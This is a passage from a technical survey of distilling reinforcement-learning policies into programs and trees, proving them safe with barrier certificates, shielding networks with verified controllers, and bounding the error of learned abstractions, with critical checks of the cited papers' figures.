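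*Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) uses a language model instead of a policy network. The model receives a weak initial program and a description of the task. It then repeatedly revises the code, runs it and studies the results, producing up to 30 candidate programs per round. A new version replaces the old one if it scores higher on average over a fixed set of development episodes. The final program runs without the language model and is scored on different episodes.

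The benchmark has 27 control tasks, from cart-pole to a simulated humanoid, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The initial programs averaged 0.204. The best of ten language models, Claude Opus 5, raised the average to 0.728, while networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, averaged 0.656. Most of the lead came from the 11 tasks with discrete actions, where the programs averaged 0.864 and PPO averaged 0.733. On the 16 tasks with continuous actions, the programs averaged 0.633 and PPO averaged 0.603. PPO had one training run per task, of at most a million steps, so these results are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could achieve with more effort.

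A language model can also control a system directly, but slowly. In one test, GLM-5.3 kept the pole up for all 500 steps of an episode, which took more than nine hours.

Zheng and colleagues found that the first successful revision usually brought most of a run's total improvement, with a median of 91%. Successful changes to a program's structure also contributed much more than changes to its constants. The language model thus seems to supply the program structure that Verma and colleagues wrote by hand in their sketch.

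Zheng and colleagues prove nothing about the resulting programs. The programs never copy a policy's actions, so there is no fidelity to measure and no fidelity-based bound applies. The acceptance test uses an average over sampled episodes, and one of their learning curves shows a large gain during development followed by a weak final score.

### Are extracted programs readable?

Verma and colleagues say that their programs are readable by construction and that this readability is hard to demonstrate by experiment. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that people can explain and edit its extracted programs, which are trees that test combinations of meaningful features.

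*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* tries to measure readability without human subjects. It distinguishes the difficulty of working out one action from the difficulty of reading the whole policy. A single action may be easy to work out from a tree with thousands of nodes, even though the whole tree is too large to read. The researchers distilled networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. They rewrote policies as plain Python with every operation spelled out, then used the time to compute an action as a proxy for how hard it is to work out, and the size of the code as a proxy for how hard the whole policy is to read.

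Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by computing time, but when it was measured by size, a small network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A small network offered the best balance of readability and return on a lunar landing task, and a tree did on Pong, so no class was best on every task. None of the distilled policies reached the target score in Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables.

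The researchers checked their proxies against the conclusions of earlier user studies. But neither proxy measures whether a reader understands what a program is for. An example comes from *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022), which extracts programs from a network that swings a pendulum up and balances it. After four rounds, the search found this policy:

```
u = x1 * cos(exp(sign(x3 - 1 + exp(x2)^2)))
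```

It is short, and almost nobody could say what it does. But the sign is either 1 or −1 (ignoring exact ties), so the cosine has only two possible values. If θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity, the program simplifies to

```
if ω + exp(2*sin θ) > 1:  u = -0.91*cos θ
else:                     u =  0.93*cos θ
```

Here x1 is the cosine and x2 is the sine. The paper lists them the other way round, but its hand-written controller makes sense only in this order. Near the top, the policy pushes against the pendulum's lean and motion. Near the bottom, it pushes in the direction of motion, which builds up the swing. The two versions compute the same function and are similar in length, but only the second is easy to explain.

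The search later found a 121-token program that imitated the network more closely. This program's reward was only slightly higher, and the paper calls it significantly less interpretable.

Studies with people can test readability directly. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 participants see situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree and predict which action the tree will choose. The study measures their accuracy, response time and trust in the tree. It includes only one tree and no other kind of policy, so it cannot show whether trees are more readable than the alternatives. Predicting single actions also differs from spotting a fault such as the one in rule 4 of the DoorKey program, which requires reasoning over many steps.

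### Is distillation needed?

The racing programs were far worse without a teacher, and so were the cart-pole trees that Bastani and colleagues compared with VIPER's.

These comparisons show that particular direct methods were weak, but other direct methods now exist. Marton and colleagues introduced SYMPOL in 2025, which optimises a decision tree directly to avoid the information lost in converting a network. The trees that *VESPA* repaired and verified on MountainCar were also trained directly by reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues used a language model as the teacher for their programs, without a neural policy to copy.

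Another option is to train a network that is already a set of rules. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses networks whose hidden units compute logical formulas. The first layer turns the state into true-or-false facts, such as "x = 3". Each hidden unit then computes the AND or the OR of some of these facts. A weight between 0 and 1 determines whether a fact is included, with 0.5 as the cut-off. The final layer scores each action by adding up the weights of the formulas that are true.

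Gradient-based training is difficult because true-or-false values do not change smoothly, so the network computes its output with the exact logic and its gradients with a smooth approximation. The policy that runs during training is already the logical one, so no later conversion can introduce new errors.

Putrich and colleagues still trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies, so their experiments do not show that distillation is unnecessary. They do show how much the form of the student affects verification. On 26 planning problems, they tried to determine within 24 hours whether each policy could ever reach a failure state:

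| Policy | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Students that copy the chosen action | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Students that copy the score of every action | 4 | 12 | 10 |

In one case, verification time fell from more than six hours for the teacher to 43 seconds for the student. Teachers and students were verified with different solvers, so the times reflect the solver as well as the policy. The faster verification mostly showed that students were unsafe. Many of the undecided teachers were unsafe too, since simulation found a run that ended in failure in 18 of the 21 cases.

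The students that copied scores were proved safe more often than those that copied only choices, perhaps because a very low score marks an action as dangerous, information that a choice alone doesn't provide. But a policy that goes round in circles forever also counts as safe, and the versions of these students chosen for verification reached the goal in only 57% of runs on average, compared with 83% for the teachers.

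On a transport problem, one student was proved safe although its teacher was unsafe. Extraction removed a fault here, whereas in toy Pong it had introduced one that the network did not have.

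## Programs synthesised with a safety proof, and their use as shields

The methods described so far extract a tree or program first and attempt a proof afterwards, which sometimes fails. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) makes the proof part of the search. It searches for the program that acts most like the network among those it can prove safe. The network still controls the system most of the time, but the program takes over for a step whenever the network's action would lead out of the region that the proof covers.

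### Searching near the network

The aim is to solve

```
maximise    closeness of program P to the network
subject to  P is provably safe in the environment
```

Zhu and colleagues cannot search the provably safe programs directly, so they look for a program that stays safe in simulation and then try to prove it. Their programs are built from linear formulas, such as a = θ₁η + θ₂ω for a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω. The search for θ₁ and θ₂ works as follows:

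1. Set all coefficients to zero.
2. Pick a random direction, and make two new programs by moving the coefficients slightly forwards and backwards along it.
3. Run both programs. At each state they visit, subtract the distance between the program's action and the network's from the program's score. Subtract a large penalty instead if the state is unsafe.
4. Move the coefficients towards the program with the better score, and repeat from step 2 until they settle.

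As in DAgger, the states come from the student's own runs. For a pendulum that starts within 20° of upright, the search found a = −12.05η − 5.87ω. Nothing limits how far this program differs from the network at states the runs did not visit, but the safety proof does not depend on such a limit.

The network makes it easier to find a safe program. Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a linear pendulum program directly, with actions restricted to between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe one, despite much tuning. They found one quickly when they used a network as the teacher.

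### Barrier certificates

To prove a program safe, Zhu and colleagues look for a barrier certificate, here a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

```
E(s) > 0            for every unsafe state s
E(s) <= 0           for every starting state s
E(s') - E(s) <= 0   for every step from s to s' under the program
```

The set φ of states where E ≤ 0 is an inductive invariant, because E never increases. For the earlier system s' = 1.1s + a with the program a = −0.6s, the function E = s² − 1 works, since each step changes E by −0.75s².

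The third condition is stricter than safety requires. E could sometimes rise, as long as it stayed at or below zero once it got there. But the stricter condition makes the search easier, because any weighted average of two functions that meet all three conditions also meets them. This makes the search a convex problem that efficient solvers can handle. The user chooses the highest power allowed in E, usually 4, and a sum-of-squares solver looks for the coefficients.

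This method needs polynomial equations in discrete time. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace terms such as sines with Taylor approximations and advance the physics in steps of 0.01 seconds with Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step.

### Covering the starting states piece by piece

If the solver finds no certificate, the program may still be safe, because a higher-degree polynomial might have worked. The failure also gives no hint about what to change. Zhu and colleagues deal with this through counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Abate describes the general method as an exchange between an imprecise learner, which guesses a solution, and a formal verifier, which returns a case where the guess fails. Here a counterexample is any starting state that no proof covers yet:

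1. Pick an uncovered starting state s₀.
2. Synthesise a program for the starting states within a distance r of s₀. At first, r is large enough to include all of them.
3. Look for a certificate. If there is none, halve r and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise, store the program with its invariant φ, and count every state in φ as covered.
5. Repeat until an SMT solver confirms that the invariants together contain all starting states.

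Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its position x and velocity y change at the rates

```
dx/dt = y
dy/dt = -0.6y - x - x³ + a
```

The oscillator starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. It is unsafe if either exceeds 5 in size. The first s₀ was (−0.46, −0.36). After shrinking the region around it, the method found the controller a = 0.39x − 1.41y and a certificate E₁. This certificate does not cover the starting state (2.249, 2), so the method started again from there and found a = 0.88x − 2.34y with a certificate E₂. At the corners of the starting region, the coefficients printed in the paper give these values:

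| Starting state (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | 213 |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 |
| (2.5, −2) | 561 | −105 |
| (2.5, 2) | 1,678 | −7 |

The first certificate covers the corners on the left and the second covers those on the right. The SMT solver confirmed that together they cover the whole region, which gives the program

```
if E1(x, y) <= 0:    a = 0.39x - 1.41y
elif E2(x, y) <= 0:  a = 0.88x - 2.34y
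else:                abort
```

From a permitted start, the program never reaches the last line, because each controller keeps the state inside its own invariant.

In continuous time, the first controller is safe from every start, although Zhu and colleagues write that neither controller is safe from every start by itself. Their proofs show only that neither certificate covers every start. The first controller changes the second equation to dy/dt = −2.01y − 0.61x − x³. The quantity V = y²/2 + 0.305x² + x⁴/4 then never increases, because its rate of change is −2.01y². V is below 13.7 at every start, so x stays between −2.7 and 2.7. If y ever reached 5, this limit on V would put x between −1.3 and 1.3, where dy/dt is negative, so y could not go any higher. The same argument applies at −5. The program has two branches because neither certificate found by the proof search covers every start,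 and a reader could wrongly conclude that the oscillator needs two kinds of control.

### The shield

Zhu and colleagues note that the program's proof "does not automatically lift to a safety argument of the neural network". One remedy would be to prove that the network stays within the proof's margin everywhere. They instead check each of the network's actions just before it takes effect:

```
next = model(state, network(state))
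if next is in φ:   use network(state)
else:              use program(state)
```

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) traces shields like this one to the Simplex architecture, a design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one.

The shielded system is safe whatever the network does, because it never leaves φ, and φ contains no unsafe state. It starts in φ. At each step, the shield allows the network's action only if it has checked that the next state will be in φ. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which keeps the system in φ because φ is an invariant of the program.

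The proof requires the model to predict the next state correctly, but it doesn't depend on the network's weights, training or accuracy. If a disturbance can push the system, the shield must also check that every next state the disturbance allows is in φ.

With a shield, even the earlier student that copies a = −0.6s except between 0.90 and 0.91 is safe. The shield replaces the student's action in that interval and lets it act freely everywhere else in φ. The guarantee covers the network and shield together, so it no longer holds if someone removes the shield.

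### How often the program takes over

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, each with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. In seven of them, the network was never unsafe and the shield never intervened. In the others, the shield prevented every unsafe run. These are five of those tasks:

| Task | Variables | Unsafe runs without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
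|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The pendulum had to stay within 23° of upright, and its program has three branches. The shield changed 65 of five million actions and prevented all 60 unsafe runs.

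The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles, so lower is better. The self-driving car took 145.9 steps under the shielded network and 513.6 under the program alone. The system settled faster under the shielded network in all 15 tasks, which is the main reason to keep the network once a safe program exists.

The shield has to correct a poor network more often. In the platoon, it intervened 27 times for each unsafe run it prevented, because the network often chose another unsafe action straight after a correction. The oscillator in the table is a larger system than the Duffing example, with 18 variables, 16 of which belong to a filter that smooths the signal. Its network was unsafe in 371 runs, and the shield replaced about 1.9% of its actions. Zhu and colleagues found that about a quarter of these replacements were unnecessary. This can happen because a state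 outside φ, which the proof does not cover, may still be safe.

A higher-degree certificate can describe a larger invariant, which leaves the network more freedom, but the certificate takes longer to compute. In a separate test on the self-driving task, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions from 128,851 to 123,671 and increased the extra running time from 7% to 27%. On the platoon task, the solver found no degree-8 certificate within two hours. The test's intervention counts are far higher than those in the table for the same tasks, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain why, so the test's counts are useful only for comparing degrees.

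If the environment or the safety requirement changes, engineers can replace the shield and keep the network. When Zhu and colleagues made a pendulum 0.3 kg heavier than the one its network had learned to control, the network was unsafe in 77 of 1,000 runs. They synthesised a new shield in 581 seconds, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. The new shield intervened 8,748 times and prevented all 77 failures. When they added an obstacle to the self-driving task, a new shield for that task intervened 108,320 times, because the network had never learned to avoid the obstacle.

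A shielded system has to run the network at every step, which can be too slow for small devices. In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) build a controller that runs without the network. They extract a decision tree from the network and set up a game between the controller and its environment. The controller must meet the safety requirement whatever the environment does, and it earns a reward each time it chooses the same action as the tree. In their example, a taxi must visit a petrol station at fixed intervals, but the network was trained only to collect passengers. Their games have finitely many states, so the method does not directly apply to the continuous systems that Zhu and colleagues study.

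### When the model is wrong

A shielded network can be more sensitive than the program to errors in the model. Suppose the real system is s' = 1.12s + a, but the shield uses s' = 1.1s + a. At s = 0.9, the network chooses a = 0.01. The shield predicts a next state of exactly 1 and allows the action, but the system moves to 1.018, which is unsafe. The program would have moved it to 0.468. The program's proof has a margin of 0.5, but the shield allows actions that leave no margin. If engineers know that the model's error is at most 0.1, they can restore the guarantee by allowing only actions with a predicted next state between −0.9 and 0.9.

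Zhu and colleagues allow for disturbances of limited size. They assume that engineers can find accurate limits by fitting a normal distribution to observed disturbances. But a normal distribution has no largest value, so a rare disturbance can exceed any limit chosen this way.

Euler's method and Taylor approximations introduce errors of their own, and their certificates do not account for these. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, avoid both by proving certificates for the original equations. A language model suggests a controller and a certificate. SMT solvers then try to prove each condition, and if they fail, the language model writes a proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. One of their examples is

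```
dx1/dt = x2 + u1
dx2/dt = -0.3*x1 - 0.2*(1 + cos x1)*x2 - 0.1*x1³ + u2
```

The language model suggested u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). Its certificate, with the sign changed to match the conditions above, is E = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The starting states lie inside the circle E = 0 and the unsafe states lie outside it, so it is enough to show that E is falling everywhere on the circle. The only suitable SMT solver timed out after 30 seconds because of the cosine. The Lean proof uses only the bound that a cosine is never below −1. This means the cosine term never increases E, and the other terms make E fall at a rate of at least 0.3.

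Cao and colleagues obtained complete proofs for 81 of 105 systems. They also ran five earlier tools on the 51 systems that at least one of the tools could handle. The tools certified 19 systems by the tools' own standards, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions. Some of the others relied on a numerical tolerance in the solver. The controllers in *LLM2Cert* do not copy a network, but a controller with a complete proof could serve as the program in a shield. The proof would not account for any mismatch between the equations and the real machine.

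### When the dynamics are unknown

Without a model, engineers can estimate one from data, but a simple estimate can be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose an action was tried 100 times in some state and never caused a crash. The observed crash rate is zero, but the true rate could still be several percent.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes a range for each transition probability and builds a shield that works for the worst values in those ranges. If the environment has 1,000 possible transitions and all the ranges must be correct at once with 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 10% for the crash rate after 100 crash-free trials. After 20,000 crash-free trials, the limit is 0.05%.

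They prove that, if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the shield keeps the chance of ever breaking the safety rule below a chosen limit. In their tests, shields based on simple estimates often exceeded this limit when data were scarce. Shields based on the ranges stayed within it but earned less reward, and with too few samples the method could not build a shield. The method also needs a simulator that can try every action in every state of a finite safety model. The user has to know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability any of them can have.

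*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty, to learn the dynamics of continuous systems. For each future step, the shield predicts a region likely to contain the state if the network acts once and a simple backup controller then takes over. It allows the network's action if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside a known invariant.

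The shield accepts a small risk at each step, and these risks add up. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, limiting the risk to 1 in 10,000 per step guarantees a 90% chance of safety over 1,000 steps. This guarantee holds only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and its errors are close to normally distributed. Early in training the estimates were poor, and some runs were unsafe. The method also needs a backup controller with a proved invariant from the start, so someone must already know part of the dynamics.

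A shield can be safe but useless for the task, as it was in Hopper. The robot never fell, but the shield replaced the network's action at every step. The robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small invariant around the robot's balanced position.

*RECREG*, by the same two researchers, compares what a shield can guarantee with different amounts of knowledge. If the transition probabilities are known exactly, the shield can limit risk from the first step of training onward. If the shield estimates them from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns the risk of each action directly, without a model, the guarantee holds only once learning has converged. The researchers prove these results for environments with finitely many states, and their version for large networks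 relies on an accurately calibrated model. Their shields can also enforce rules that depend on the past, such as "never enter the second room before visiting the first", by adding a small memory to the state.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents a shield for systems whose dynamics change between runs, for example because a robot has become heavier. The shield infers the change from recent behaviour and blocks actions whose predicted outcome is too uncertain. It reduced safety violations in simulation, but its theoretical guarantee bounds only the average rate of violations, so individual runs can still be unsafe.

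### Larger systems

If no program of the chosen form can be proved safe near some starting state, the method of Zhu and colleagues keeps halving the region around that state forever. Finding one certificate for a large region also becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids this search. It proves an invariant only for a small region around a steady state, where a simple linear controller works, and trains a second network to bring the system back to this region safely. At each step, the shield simulates that recovery from the current state and allows only actions after which a safe recovery will still be possible. The recovery network needs no proof of its own, because the simulation tests what it would do from the system's actual state. A better recovery network lets the system operate safely in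 more states.

One test of the method used a simulated drone with ten state variables. The drone had to follow a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres, but it also had to stay below a ceiling at 3 metres. It stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test runs. Its average distance from the loop was 0.59 metres, compared with 1.34 metres when a hand-designed controller handled the recovery. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds.

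When Yun and colleagues removed the shield after training, every run became unsafe. This is unsurprising, since the loop passes through the ceiling and the network had always trained with the shield. A network trained without the shield was also safe once they added it, but it followed the loop 41–45% less accurately. Training with the shield therefore helps with the problem of frequent overrides, because the network learns to perform well within the shield's limits.

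The method still needs an accurate model of the drone. Its proof also assumes that the safety conditions hold at every moment of the simulated recovery, but the software checks them only at a finite number of moments. Yun and colleagues argue that these checks are sufficient if the physics is smooth and the controller acts often enough.

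## Checking an abstraction and drawing conclusions about the network

A shield keeps a system safe without proving anything about the network inside it. Engineers who want to run the network without a shield can instead build and analyse an abstraction, a simpler model of the policy and its environment. What they can conclude about the network depends on how the abstraction relates to it.

Suppose a drone may crash on at most 1% of its flights, and the analysis of an abstraction gives a crash probability of 0.3%.

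- A sound abstraction includes every behaviour of the original system. The network's crash probability is then at most 0.3%.
- An approximate abstraction with a proved error can miss some behaviours, but there is a proved limit on how far its answers can be off. If that limit is 0.5 percentage points, the network's crash probability is at most 0.8%.
- An empirical surrogate resembles the network on sampled states. The 0.3% is then a prediction about the network and puts no limit on its crash probability.

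A sound abstraction can also include behaviours that the network does not have, so if the analysis had given 3%, the network might still meet the 1% limit.

### Enclosing everything the network can do

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build a sound abstraction from the network's own weights. Their networks choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state, and the environment is a known function that gives the next state exactly. They want to know how likely the system is to reach a failure state within k steps:

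1. Divide the starting states into flat-sided regions.
2. For each region and action, compute limits on the probability with which the network takes that action anywhere in the region.
3. Compute a region that contains every state to which the action can lead.
4. Repeat from the new regions until k steps are covered.
5. Find the highest failure probability that all these limits allow.

They prove that the true failure probability never exceeds the result of step 5 for any starting state in the region. The limits in step 2 hold for every state in the region, so the proof does not depend on samples.

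However, the bound can be far too high. Suppose the network takes a fatal action with probability 0.01 in most of a region and 0.03 in one corner. The abstraction has to allow 0.03 at every step, which gives a bound of 26% over ten steps. If the system never enters the corner, the true probability is 9.6%. Splitting off the corner as its own region lowers the bound. Bacci and Parker found that simple ways of building the abstraction gave bounds too high to be useful, so their method samples states to decide where to split.

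Their earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), applies the same idea to networks whose chosen action sometimes fails to take effect. Both methods need the equations of the environment and a limit on the number of steps.

### Learning a small model of an unknown environment

When the equations are unknown, *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) describes how to learn an abstraction from data and bound its error.

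Delgrange and colleagues start from bisimulation, an exact form of equivalence. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels (such as "safe" or "goal") and if each action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Bisimilar systems satisfy the same properties. But a tiny difference in one reward is enough to break bisimilarity, as the slides for *Distillation of RL Policies through Bisimilar Latent Models with Formal Guarantees* point out. They therefore use a bisimulation distance, the largest difference in value between two states over all the properties that a chosen logic can express. It is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar.

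To build the abstraction, they record runs of the original network and train an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code from which it can approximately reconstruct the input. The training produces three things:

- an encoder e, which turns each real state s into a string of bits e(s), the latent state
- a latent model, which is an MDP over these strings with its own rewards and transition probabilities
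- a latent policy, which imitates the original network but sees only the latent state

If the real actions are continuous, the latent policy chooses from a few latent actions, and another part of the network translates its choice into a real action. The code for a latent state has 9 bits for cart-pole, which allows 512 states, and 16 bits for a lunar landing task, which allows 65,536. The lunar landing task has five latent actions. A model checker can explore models of this size completely.

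The latent policy can run in the latent model, where the model checker analyses it, or in the real environment, where the encoder translates each state for it. The error bounds apply to the difference between these two runs. They do not cover the original network, which the slides mark "No guarantee". To benefit from the bounds, an engineer has to deploy the latent policy with its encoder.

### The losses and the bounds

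Two losses measure how well the latent model matches the environment. In the formulas below, R and P are the rewards and transition probabilities of the environment, and R' and P' are those of the latent model:

```
reward loss:
  L_R = average of |R(s,a) - R'(e(s),a)|

transition loss:
  L_P = average distance between the true distribution of e(next state)
        and the prediction P'( . | e(s),a)
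```

The averages are over the states that the latent policy visits in the long run in the real environment. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

Let Q be the latent policy's value in the real environment and Q' its value in the latent model. Delgrange and colleagues prove four bounds:

```
for the return:
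  average |Q - Q'|                 ≤ (L_R + γ*K_V*L_P) / (1-γ)

for reaching a labelled set of states:
  average |Q - Q'|                 ≤ γ*L_P / (1-γ)

for the bisimulation distance with rewards:
  average distance(s, e(s))        ≤ L_R + γ*L_P*K_R / (1 - γ*K_P)

for the bisimulation distance with labels:
  average distance(s, e(s))        ≤ γ*L_P / (1-γ)
```

Under the latent policy, K_R is the largest difference in expected reward between any two latent states, and K_P is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two latent states. K_V is the smaller of K_R/(1 − γK_P) and the largest expected latent reward, in absolute value, divided by 1 − γ.

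The second bound follows from how often the model and the environment diverge. At each step, they do so with an average probability of at most L_P, after which the value of the property can differ by at most 1. Discounting each later step by another factor of γ gives L_P(γ + γ² + …), which is γL_P/(1−γ).

The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The environment is ergodic, so each policy has a single long-run distribution over states. Tasks that restart after each episode meet this condition. In other tasks, the bounds apply only within sets of states that the system eventually enters and never leaves.
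- Rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2. If the limits of the reward are known, rescaling achieves this.
- The encoder preserves labels, so two states with the same code have the same labels. Delgrange and colleagues ensure this by reserving some of the bits for the labels.

All four bounds are averages, and the error at a particular state can be much larger. Suppose every episode starts in the same state and lasts 200 steps. The starting state accounts for one visit in 200, so an average error of 0.001 allows an error of 0.2 at the start. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference in value between two real states that share a code, and this bound grows as those states are visited less often. If each accounts for one visit in 10,000, the bound is 20,000 times the average bound.

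### How tight the bounds are in practice

In tests on five standard control tasks, the latent policies eventually reached about the same return as the original networks. The reward loss stayed low, but the transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ) is 99, so these losses give bounds of about 20 to 59 on the difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1. A bound of 0.01 would require a transition loss of about 0.0001.

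Delgrange and colleagues write that the measured losses themselves bound the bisimulation distance and the difference in value. For properties about labels, their claim leaves out the factor γ/(1−γ) and is true only if γ is at most 0.5.

The high losses come partly from grouping states. Suppose a car takes five steps to cross the set of positions that share one code. The latent model's best prediction is that the car stays in the set with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2. This prediction is off by 0.2 on the four steps where the car stays and by 0.8 on the step where it leaves, so the average loss is 0.32 even though the model has the frequencies exactly right.

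The true transition loss is hard to measure in an environment with random transitions, so Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper limit on it from a run of the latent policy:

```
estimate = average of 1 - P'(e(next state) | e(s),a)
```

If the next state depends on a fair coin and the latent model predicts this correctly, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. They note that the true loss may therefore be lower than their figures. But when the current state and action fully determine the next state, as in cart-pole between restarts, the estimate measures the true loss, so randomness cannot explain a high value.

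Their sampling guarantee says how long the run has to be. With probability at least 1 − δ, both estimates are within ε of the quantities they estimate after

```
T ≥ log(4/δ) / (2*ε²)
```

steps. For the values they chose, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this is 33,424 steps. An error of 0.01 in the loss becomes 0.99 in the bound at γ = 0.99, however, and reducing that to 0.01 would take about 330 million steps. They collected 200,000 per task. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form requires independent samples, while consecutive steps of a run are usually correlated.

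The latent policy can also perform badly when it reaches states that the original network never visited, as in ordinary behaviour cloning. For two of the five tasks, Delgrange and colleagues trained the original network from a wider range of starting states and let the latent policy choose some actions while they collected data.

### The Wasserstein follow-up

The first method trains the autoencoder with a stand-in for the transition loss, so training does not directly minimise the quantities in the bounds. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) includes the losses in the training objective, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move and how far to turn one distribution into another. It produces latent policies up to ten times faster. The paper also explains that measuring the losses on runs of the original network is not enough, because the bounds concern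 the states that the latent policy visits.

The transition losses were still between 0.13 and 0.65. A model checker then computed the value of a failure property in each latent model, such as the pole leaving its safe range before the episode ends. The slides give values from 0 to about 0.07 for the five tasks, including 0.032 for cart-pole. Even with the lowest loss, the bound on the difference between the latent model and the real environment would be about 13.

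The 0.032 is also a discounted value, not a crash probability. A failure at step t counts as γ^t, so a policy that always fails at step 343 would score 0.032 too, if episodes lasted that long.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) calls current estimates of abstraction error "conservative and often static". A policy that keeps learning can reach states where nobody has measured the error. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that finds a shortcut through a warehouse. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there, so the data contain no forklifts. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot learns and marking such routes as uncertified.

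### Decision trees as stand-ins for drone networks

Farooq and Iqbal use decision trees as empirical surrogates for the networks that steer a team of drones. The drones have 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid and exchange messages from a set of 128 codes. Some tools need no surrogate because they query the network at every state of a finite model, but Farooq and Iqbal report that these tools handle only a single agent.

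Farooq and Iqbal translated the five-drone trees, with their fidelity of 97.9%, into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Two other parts of this model are estimates:

- At each leaf of a tree, the drone takes the leaf's action with a probability p and a random other action the rest of the time. They estimate p from how often the leaf matches the network.
- To check for collisions, the model follows two drones at a time. The others move according to probabilities that the researchers estimated from 1,000 simulated runs, with a separate estimate for each of 48 kinds of situation.

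PRISM computes the collision probability for each pair of drones. If these probabilities are correct, their sum is an upper limit on the probability of any collision. With three drones, PRISM could also analyse the whole team at once, which gave a collision probability of 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the pairs.

In the model for five drones, 16 of 18 properties held, including all five about safety. The drones took on distinct roles in 68.8% of episodes, short of the required 75%, and they captured all three targets too rarely. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and reported six of the properties:

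| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum distance always kept | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

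The three safety results differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. Farooq and Iqbal say these differences are within their 95% confidence intervals, but each is larger than the interval listed beside it. For the minimum distance, the difference is 0.6 points and the interval is ±0.29. The tree model and the networks therefore behave measurably differently. The networks did better on all six properties, but the method does not ensure this.

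A larger difference can change a verdict. If the task had required the drones to capture all targets in 45% of episodes, the tree model would have failed and the networks would have passed. Farooq and Iqbal also checked trees from two kinds of network that send continuous messages. These trees had a fidelity of about 85%, and they satisfied 13 of the properties for one kind of network and 14 for the other. Some of the extra failures may come from the trees rather than the networks.

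Farooq and Iqbal write that they verify "a probabilistic abstraction, not neural policies directly".

### Why 97.9% agreement implies so little

Their paper bounds the networks' probability of an unsafe event by the tree's probability plus the disagreement rate times the number of steps. For collisions, this gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which they call vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. A bound of 1% would require a disagreement rate of 0.0035%, which is 600 times lower.

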